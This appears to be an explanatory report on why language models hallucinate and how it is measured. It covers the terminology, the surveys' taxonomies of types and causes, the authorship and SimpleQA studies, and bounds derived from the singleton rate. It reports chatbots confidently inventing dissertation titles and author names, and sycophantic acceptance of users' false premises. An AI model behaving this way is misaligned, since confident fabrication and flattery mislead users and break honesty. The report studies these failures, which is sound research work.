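# Hallucination in language models: why it persists and how it is measured over time

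## What is a hallucination in generated text?

A hallucination is generated text that reads plausibly but is false, or that isn't supported by the source it should be based on. The term applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write about almost any subject with the same fluency whether or not the text is true.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives an example that illustrates most of what hallucination involves. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The actual dissertation, which anyone can look up, is Kalai (2001), *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie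 Mellon University, dated 16 May 2001.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, gives three systems' answers to a variant of the question about Kalai's thesis. On 9 May 2025, without web search, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 model gave a thesis on "Algebraic Methods" at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. A machine-learning theorist might have chosen any of these invented titles. GPT-4o had the right university, and MIT also has a connection to Kalai, who wrote in the acknowledgments of his real thesis that he was about to move there. Nobody has shown that this association produced Llama's answer, but true details like these make the invented parts harder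 to spot.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name DEEPSEEK, for instance, can split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

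p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model usually picks each token partly at random, so a chatbot can answer the same question with three different titles. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. If the model spreads its probability thinly over a hundred plausible titles, it still produces one of them, and that title looks as definite as one with a probability close to 1.

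Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that comes next in a huge body of text gets a high probability. OpenAI points out that this text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels for true and false. Models can learn spelling from such examples because it follows patterns, and spelling errors disappear as models grow. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, and the title of a dissertation mostly doesn't either.

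According to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, applying the predictor repeatedly yields a base model, a first rough chatbot. Post-training then refines it, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. One aim of this stage is to replace falsehoods with expressions of uncertainty. It succeeds only in part, which Kalai attributes to the usual tests rewarding guessing.

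A trained model can draw on information stored in its parameters during pretraining, or on a source supplied to it, such as a pasted document or web search results. It is hard to tell from outside whether a fact is stored in the parameters. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore use a behavioural test, counting knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one equivalent wording of the question.

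A source helps only as far as the source is right. Microsoft's website lists the same thesis, with the same report number and the same abstract, as Kalai (2001), *Better Computers for Better People*. A chatbot that found this listing and repeated its title would show perfect faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied source, and would fail on factuality, meaning agreement with the facts about the world. (The title page of the thesis itself settles which title is right.)

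### Fabrication, abstention, calibration

Definitions differ on whether a falsehood must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Horokh and Rizzo call any false information that a language model outputs a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the OpenAI work, refers to "confident, plausible falsehoods". In this report, a confident fabrication is a hallucination with no expression of doubt, so the reader has no cue to check it. All the dissertation answers above are confident fabrications.

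The alternative is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. However, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), classes a needless "Sorry, I don't know" as a separate defect, under-informativeness.

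Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and assigns equal probability to all 365 dates. These probabilities are well calibrated, but any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The fault is in giving a date without indicating that it is a guess.

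The probabilities inside real models carry some of this information. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. But post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

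### Where the word came from

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to something useful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Baker and Kanade, and to work in which a program fills in missing detail, for example to sharpen a coarse image. The word later came to mean a fault, first in captioning programs that described objects absent from the picture and then in programs that generated text.

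In research on generating text from a source, the standard meaning of "hallucination" was output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. If an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the summary contains a hallucination. Translation researchers mostly used the word more narrowly, for output with no connection to the source sentence. Ji and colleagues argue that the psychological metaphor fits because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text seems to rest on a real context that nobody can find.

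In this older usage, a summary could count as hallucinated for adding a fact that the article did not support, even if it was true. The definition does not apply to the dissertation answers, because the chatbot had no source text. Once general-purpose chatbots arrived, questions without a source became the normal case, and the meaning of the word broadened to cover answers to them. Zhang and colleagues, who sort hallucinations by what they conflict with, observe that recent research deals mostly with conflicts with world knowledge. Outside computer science, the word had hardly any definitions before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, according to the literature review in *AI Hallucinations* (2024).

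Many researchers would like to replace the term "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* recommends "fact fabrication", which avoids the negative connotations of the medical word. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient sincerely reports. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that this word does not suggest that a program perceives anything or, as "fabrication" might, that it acts with malice. Medical writers have objected that the change only replaces the stigma of one psychiatric term with the human associations of another. Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% of researchers in an earlier study preferred "fabrication", which is at most a plurality, and *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) treats the choice as an open question.

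Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" for one kind of hallucination. They ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings and under several settings. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it answers wrongly every time and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. This report uses "confabulation" only in this narrow sense, because the distinction can be tested and the word's other uses mostly mean the same as "hallucination".

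### Errors that resemble hallucination

Suppose the chatbot had said it was not sure, but the thesis may have been about boosting. The answer would still be wrong, and the broadest definitions would still count it as a hallucination, but the reader would have a reason to check it. Kim and colleagues argue that an error flagged as uncertain should not count as a hallucination. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 wanted to separate such errors from hallucinations, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

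Their labels do not fully make this separation, however. If no wording of a question gets the right answer, a single expression of doubt under any tested condition removes the question from the hallucination count. A user who asked in the original wording may still have received a wrong title stated without doubt. "Confident fabrication" is the safer term here because it describes the answer the user received.

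To lie, a model would have to output something that it represents internally as false. The three dissertation titles show no sign of this. They look like samples from a range of candidates, with no stable representation of the right title behind them. Even proof that a model can produce the right answer would not show that it lied, because people also make errors that contradict what they know. In one experiment, many people who were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues take the name "semantic illusion" from this experiment. A lie and a sincere error can consist of the same words, so identifying a lie takes evidence beyond the answer itself, such as the model's internal states or a systematic difference between its outputs in different situations.

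Sycophancy, or flattery, starts with the user's mistake. If a user asks what Kalai argued in his 2005 Harvard thesis, a model that accepts this false premise repeats a falsehood that the user supplied. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Post-training on their judgments therefore rewards agreement, which is one source of sycophancy. A fair test is to reword the question without the mistake. If the model no longer makes the error, the problem was mainly sycophancy. A model can also combine sycophancy with hallucination, as when it accepts that the Harvard thesis exists and then invents its chapters.

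Some false answers were once true. Models learn from text collected up to a cut-off date, and Zhang and colleagues list outdated material among the faults of that text. A model that names a retired official as the current one may be reproducing its sources exactly, in which case the remedy is newer data or a search tool. A model that has no information about a recent event and makes up an account of it is fabricating. The two are not always easy to distinguish. Kim and colleagues cite missing knowledge after the cut-off as one cause of confabulation, and a test with an up-to-date answer key (the reference answers that decide what counts as correct) would mark both the outdated answer and the invented one wrong. The dissertation is a clear example of fabrication partly because its title has not changed since 2001, so a wrong title cannot be an outdated one.

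### A behaviour with a rate

Nearly every model hallucinates on some questions and not on others, so the useful measure is a rate, which is the number of hallucinated answers (or single claims) divided by the total number that the test counts. OpenAI published such figures in September 2025 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 75% of the questions wrongly and 24% correctly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and 22% correctly, and abstained on 52%.

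The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives far more wrong answers. Their error rates differ by 49 points across all questions. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the difference falls to about 22 points, with about 76% of o4-mini's answers wrong against about 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's. The newer model's advantage therefore came largely from answering less often.

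How often a model hallucinates depends on the questions as well as the model. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer it is in their training data. Kalai and colleagues remark that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but the same models may get Kalai's wrong. A test that asks only about famous people will therefore give a low hallucination rate, which is a poor guide to how the model does on obscure ones.

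A model's answers also depend on the setting. In the lecture that Horokh and Rizzo recorded, Kalai showed results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more often when the prompt stated the scoring rule, including the credit for abstaining. Wording also affects the answer, although the label given to an answer can be more stable than its text. Across the conditions that Kim and colleagues tried, their Llama model repeated its exact answer only 34% of the time, while the label agreed 85% of the time. Three wrong titles for one dissertation fit this pattern, since the answers differ but all are wrong. Kim and colleagues also warn that their labels depend on which conditions they tried, since one more paraphrase can always turn up a correct answer, and they do not treat the labels as intrinsic properties of a model.

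A new version of a model can behave quite differently from its predecessor or sibling. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials in Kalai and colleagues' paper. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the one D. But R1 also wrongly put Kalai's thesis at Harvard, so its success at counting letters did not predict its accuracy about dissertations. A test result applies to one system, on one set of questions, in one setting, at one time. The dissertation answers date from May 2025 and came from models without web search, so only a new test can show whether the chatbots of October 2026 still invent a title for that thesis.

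## What types and causes do the surveys describe?

Researchers who survey hallucination classify it by type (what the output conflicts with) and by cause (what went wrong in the data, training or text generation). A reader can usually judge the type by comparing an answer with its source or with the facts. The cause is harder to establish because the same wrong sentence can come from a falsehood in the training data or from a wrong token chosen at random.

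### Types of hallucination

Ji and colleagues, following earlier work on summarisation, divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine does. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, the article on the Ebola vaccine also mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine without naming a country, so a summary saying that China has started such trials contains an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues point out that such additions can make a text more informative if true, although most researchers treat them with caution because they cannot be checked against the source.

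The source depends on the task. In data-to-text generation, where a program turns a table into prose, the source is the table. If the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, a report of "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination, and a remark that Houston has won two straight games is an extrinsic one. Researchers tolerate very little of either kind in this task or in summarisation. In dialogue, the source is the conversation so far plus any reference text, and researchers tolerate more hallucination because users also want an engaging partner. A system that says it likes "Roger Nadal", a blend of Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, has still made an intrinsic error.

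Researchers differ on what counts as a hallucination in translation. Given a Chinese sentence saying that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, Ji and colleagues label "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" as an extrinsic hallucination. Most translation researchers use the term more narrowly and would call "happily" and "with his friend" translation errors, because the rest of the sentence still follows the source. Hallucination rates for translation and summarisation can therefore measure quite different things.

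The three types that Zhang and colleagues distinguish also cover answers given without a source:

- Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from the user's material or instructions. A user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the model calls him Lucas.
- Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict what the model wrote earlier. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and ends with Stern, a former commissioner.
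- Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict world knowledge or cannot be checked against it. A model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two main groups, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination is either a contradiction, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, or a fabrication, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination can conflict with the user's instruction, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. For example, a model might answer a question instead of translating it into Spanish, name a source for the Nile that the supplied text does not give, or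 correctly derive 2x = 8 but conclude that x = 3.

The table applies the three schemes to four errors.

| Error | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article gives 2019 for the Ebola vaccine, summary gives 2021 | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context) |
| Summary adds Chinese vaccine trials that the article does not mention | Extrinsic, even if true | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context) |
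| Chatbot with no source invents a dissertation title | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Fact-conflicting | Factuality (contradiction or fabrication) |
| Answer starts with Silver and ends with Stern | Intrinsic | Context-conflicting | Faithfulness (logic) |

Some of these entries take interpretation. The Chinese trials are labeled "input-conflicting", although nothing in the article contradicts them, because Zhang and colleagues also use the label for unsupported additions. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor returned to in Japan. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned, and they call this a clear case of input conflict. Huang and colleagues likewise count it as a context error when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman and the text gives no gender. Both schemes therefore group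 contradictions of a source with additions to it, while Ji and colleagues separate the two.

The invented dissertation title fits two of Huang and colleagues' subtypes because it contradicts the real title and names a thesis that does not exist. The Ebola error contradicts both the article and the facts. If the article had given the wrong year and the summary had corrected it without comment, the summary would be true but still contain an intrinsic hallucination.

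Surveys that use the term "extrinsic" do not all define it the same way. Ji and colleagues call output extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Huang and colleagues add that it cannot be verified from "external knowledge bases" either, which would exclude a true addition found in an encyclopedia. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents both the intrinsic/extrinsic and the factuality/faithfulness distinctions, and counts true additions as extrinsic.

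*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), a chapter from the Politecnico di Milano, compares these schemes and concludes that the field still has no quantitative definition, meaning an objective measure that would settle whether a given output is a hallucination. This affects comparisons of rates, because a test that counts every unsupported addition will give a higher rate than one that counts only contradictions, even for the same answers from the same model.

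### Faults in the training data

Brunello also describes a scheme by Wang and colleagues (2023) that sorts hallucinations by the component that caused them: the model, the search system that supplies it with documents, or the process of generating text. Classifying a hallucination this way requires knowing its cause, and the evidence on causes is uneven.

Ji and colleagues describe the main data problem as source-reference divergence, where training examples contain statements that their own source does not support. WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write short biographies, pairs the box of facts in a Wikipedia article with the article's first sentence. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. Training on such pairs rewards a model for adding details, because the "correct" answers add them too. The 62% figure does not measure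 how many errors result, however. Divergence also cannot be the only cause, because Parikh and colleagues found that models still hallucinated after training on data with very little of it.

Training text also contains falsehoods. For example, a model may say that people use about 20 percent of their brain because this is a common belief online. Researchers call such an answer an imitative falsehood. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models may be more prone to it, since they memorise more of their training data. Their evidence is mostly illustrative. For instance, they assume that the claim that Edison invented the light bulb appears many times in the data. Causal evidence would require removing the claim from the data and retraining the model, which is very expensive for a large model.

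Checking the text beforehand isn't practical either. Brunello estimates that all of Wikipedia comes to about 6.26 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of a 2-trillion-token training set, and that set is small by current standards. Most of the rest comes from the web. The developers of Llama 3 filtered out duplicates and low-quality pages, but a well-written page can pass such filters and still be wrong.

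### Rare facts and the authorship study

Many of the facts a model gets wrong are stated correctly in its training data, but only rarely. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, to a mutation in the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene. They cite studies in which accuracy correlates strongly with the number of relevant training documents or with the popularity of the person or thing asked about. Kalai and colleagues prove a statistical lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern.

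*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga et al., 2026) tested this link on a large scale by asking models who wrote particular academic papers. Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often it appears in that data. They checked the proxy against Google and two large open collections of training text, and highly cited papers generally turned up more often in all three.

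They started from about 10 million randomly sampled papers, kept 1.92 million after filtering, and drew 9,108 of these across eight disciplines and thirteen levels of citation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to list the authors from the title and year alone, without web search. If M names appear in both the model's list and the true list, H names only in the model's list and U names only in the true one, the error rate for a paper is:

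(H + U) / (M + H + U)

If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus one person who is not an author, then M = 2, H = 1 and U = 1, and the error rate is 0.5. This measure counts missing authors as well as invented ones, so it is broader than a hallucination rate. The share of invented names alone followed the same trend.

For papers with at most two citations, which made up 36.9% of the 1.92 million papers, the error rate was above 0.98 for all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 0.364 for GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Citation count and error rate were negatively correlated in every discipline for every model. After controlling for the number of authors, title length, year and field, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of citations was associated with 34–36% lower odds of error. These controls rule out several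 other explanations, but the evidence is correlational because nobody varied how often a paper appeared in the training data.

The prompt required a list of names and offered no way to abstain. A chatbot allowed to say "I don't know" might do so for many of the obscure papers, so 0.98 is not an estimate of how often it would give false names when free to abstain. The models also padded their lists, giving an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were invented.

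GPT-4o was released in 2024 and the other two models in 2025, and all three now have successors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, had less than half the error rate of the others on the most cited papers, but all three failed almost completely on the least cited ones. This suggests that progress on well-known facts may not carry over to rare ones, although three models from three companies are weak evidence of a trend.

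Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions, which showed the true author list alongside three others from the same field. On papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of those authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model's errors are mostly failures to retrieve knowledge it has. If so, many of these errors may resemble Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, which disappear with different wording.

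It is also possible that the model knows which people publish together on a subject but does not remember the particular paper. If so, accuracy should drop when the wrong options include a real collaborator of the first author. It did drop, but it stayed far above chance.

### Training

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that has just written "Harvard, 2005" for a thesis from Carnegie Mellon is continuing from a mistake, and pretraining gave it little practice at recovering from one. Ji and colleagues expect the resulting errors to grow with the length of the text. This is plausible, but it is mainly inferred from how training works, and it doesn't establish what share of hallucinations exposure bias accounts for. Reinforcement learning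 trains a model on its own output, so the problem may be smaller in current chatbots than in the systems that Ji and colleagues surveyed.

The term "exposure bias" has more than one meaning. In the scheme that Brunello takes from Wang and colleagues, it means a tendency to produce text like the majority of the pretraining data, for example by repeating gender stereotypes. Two papers that attribute hallucination to exposure bias may therefore describe different problems.

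Fine-tuning can add errors of its own. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions and the desired answers. If an answer contains a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, this trains the model to assert things it has no basis for. According to Huang and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found that models struggled to learn new facts this way and hallucinated more as they did learn them. Huang and colleagues describe this as a correlation. However, researchers can change the share of new facts in fine-tuning data and hold the rest fixed, so this kind of evidence can come closer to showing a cause than a comparison between popular and obscure topics can.

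Traditional fine-tuning also required an answer to every example question, so the model was not trained to express uncertainty. Tests that reward guessing further encourage it to answer when unsure.

Some researchers also blame the architecture. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when they compute the next one. As the text gets longer, attention can spread too thinly, and the model can miss a detail. Liu and colleagues, whose work Brunello describes, link this to reasoning errors they call attention glitches, and report that training for sharper attention helps reduce them. This evidence comes from an intervention, but it concerns failures to carry information from one part of a text to another, so it is more relevant to faithfulness than to invented facts.

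### Generation

The software that picks each token can introduce errors even if the model's probabilities are good. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. At T = 1, the software picks the wrong word 20% of the time. This rises to about 33% at T = 2 and falls to about 6% at T = 0.5.

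Ji and colleagues cite Dziri and colleagues, as does Brunello, for the finding that methods that make text more varied are associated with more hallucination. One such method is top-k sampling, which picks at random among the k most likely tokens. Ji and colleagues report a positive correlation and conjecture that it arises because randomness makes unexpected content more likely. A causal reading is reasonable, since an experimenter can change the sampling method without changing the model.

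But removing the randomness would not remove hallucination. If the most probable title for a dissertation is wrong, a model at a temperature near zero will give the same wrong title almost every time. Always choosing the most likely token also tends to make text repetitive, which is why developers rarely do it.

An early mistake can also affect everything after it. Once a model has wrongly named Harvard as someone's university, the most fluent continuation is one that fits, perhaps naming a Harvard adviser and department. Huang and colleagues compare this to a snowball, and suggest that models give too much attention to nearby words, including their own, and too little to the source.

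Figures from the authorship study fit this account. Where GPT-4o got at least one author right, its error rate rose from 34.2% for the first name in its list to 75.5% for the tenth. However, it also missed the true tenth author far more often than the true first author, so later names may be harder to recall. A cleaner test would insert a false statement into a half-written answer and compare how the model continues with and without it.

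Finally, a model can have the right information and fail to use it. Ji and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that large pretrained models favoured what they had memorised over the text supplied to them. Huang and colleagues describe the "reversal curse" found by Berglund and colleagues, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. In both studies, researchers tested the models' behaviour knowing what information the models had received, so the results are stronger evidence than an isolated wrong answer.

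### How much of this applies to current models?

The surveys agree that data, training and generation all contribute to hallucination. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surveys share many sources. For example, Brunello draws on both Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues for the list of data faults.

Some of the evidence is also old. Ji and colleagues first published their survey before ChatGPT existed. Their report that 25% of summaries from state-of-the-art systems contained hallucinations comes from an analysis of three summarisation programs of that period. They also attribute some errors to a faulty encoder, a separate part of the network that reads the source. Most current language models have no separate encoder, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to them, though they can still misread a source.

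Claims about which type is most common also go out of date. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) focuses on extrinsic hallucinations because Bang and colleagues had rarely found intrinsic ones in models such as the ChatGPT of early 2023. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues considered conflicts with the input or with earlier output especially likely when the text is long. Models now often work with long documents, so a low rate on short inputs in 2023 is weak evidence that intrinsic hallucinations are rare today.

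Brunello omits the original examples for Wang and colleagues' scheme because they came from outdated models, and observes that errors from missing knowledge are becoming less frequent as training sets grow. That may be true on average, but it depends heavily on the questions. In the authorship study, even the 2025 models got nearly everything wrong on rarely cited papers.

### The signal for a familiar name

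Rarity in the data doesn't explain why a model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes makes something up. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where they work. They used circuit tracing, which identifies features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) and follows how they strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces an answer.

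Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports research on a model that declines to answer by default. Unless something inhibits them, certain circuits lead the model to say that it can't answer. When a question concerns something the model knows, another group of features becomes active and inhibits these circuits, so the model answers. For example, it answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

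This mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. The familiarity suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model claimed fairly consistently that he plays chess. This is causal evidence, because the researchers induced the fabrication by changing the model's internal signal. It comes from one small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so other models may work differently.

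Zhong and colleagues found a related signal in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The models' internal activity just before the first word of an answer predicted about 60% of the variation in a paper's citation count (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for the title alone. Suppressing this signal caused more errors on papers that the model otherwise attributed correctly than random changes of the same size did. So the signal affects the answer, although the experiment doesn't show that frequency in the training data created it.

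Zhong and colleagues found the most errors on the most obscure papers, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline when it didn't recognise a name. The two studies probably differ because Zhong and colleagues' prompt didn't allow the models to decline. When a model is free to abstain, it may be most likely to fabricate confidently about people and papers that it has seen mentioned but knows little about. A test that used only famous names and completely unknown ones would miss these cases.

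## What do the mathematical results prove?

The authorship study found that errors become more common as facts become rarer, but this correlation doesn't show that models must behave that way. Several groups have looked for proofs that apply to any architecture or training method. One paper proves that hallucination is inevitable, and another proves that enough training data can make it negligible. These theorems can both be true because the first is about how many questions a model gets wrong, and the second about how likely anyone is to ask them.

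### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that looks easier than writing, judging whether a statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half the time, the judge receives a valid statement, drawn in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. Otherwise it receives an error, with every error equally likely. The judge's misclassification rate is the share of these statements that it labels wrongly.

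Any language model can serve as such a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejected otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model which judges badly must also generate errors. For any training distribution that contains only valid statements, and any base model:

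err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misclassification rate of the same model when it serves as the judge.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements above the threshold, p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives them, and p(A) is their share of the training distribution. It measures miscalibration at this one threshold.

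The proof has separate cases for falsehoods that the judge accepts and valid statements that it rejects. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, but each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test. The model therefore generates an accepted falsehood at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model assigns about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for little of this, because each gets at most 1/|E| and there are few of them compared with the errors. Nearly all of the 30%, which is again twice the judge's loss, must therefore go to errors. The term δ bounds the calibration error in "about 30%", and |V|/|E| bounds the share that goes to valid statements below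 the threshold.

Chatbots answer questions, so the paper also gives a version with prompts:

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

Here V_c and E_c are the sets of valid and erroneous responses to a prompt c. The maximum and minimum run over all prompts, and the threshold becomes 1/min |E_c|.

An example with one birthday shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the prompt asks for the birthday of someone whom the training data never mention, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are false, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365,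 or 99.726%.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up slightly would reduce the penalty. When training can no longer improve the model through such simple rescaling, δ is close to zero.

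There is less direct evidence for this, because GPT-4's calibration plots come from a multiple-choice exam, while the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own samples exceed the threshold.

### Facts that appear once

Calculating an error rate from the inequality requires knowing how often the model would judge wrongly. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. They assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know". Birthdays come close to this, because knowing many people's birthdays doesn't help predict someone else's.

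If a person is missing from the training data, the model's output can't depend on their true date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn after training. The judge's expected misclassification rate on that person is then ½, however it labelled the 365 candidates. The bound doubles this to roughly 1, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of questions whose answers were missing from its training data.

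Statisticians can estimate the share of facts missing from a corpus, although nobody can count those facts directly. A statement removed at random from the corpus would be new to someone who had read all the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once therefore estimates the probability that the next statement will be new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

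Kalai and colleagues adapt it as the singleton rate, sr. A singleton is a prompt that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know", and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Because N counts examples rather than people, a corpus of ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people, has a singleton rate of 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

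In the arbitrary-facts model, with a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which:

err ≥ sr − 2/min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. How close the guaranteed minimum is to 20% depends on the amount of data. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples, correction terms lower the minimum by about 12 percentage points, to 7.7%. With a billion examples, they lower it by only about one point, to 18.9%.

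The errors are about people who never appeared in the training text. The number of singletons, or once-seen facts, only indicates how many such people there are, and a model with a good memory can get those facts right. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person with the same frequency as in the training text, so questions about Einstein count heavily. The error rate could be much higher on a test with the same number of questions about each person.

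The paper also shows that a calibrated model's error rate can come close to the lower bound. An efficient algorithm can memorise every answer it has seen and guess evenly among the possible answers to every other question. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20%. The singleton rate therefore nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach on arbitrary facts.

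### The 2023 theorem and invented references

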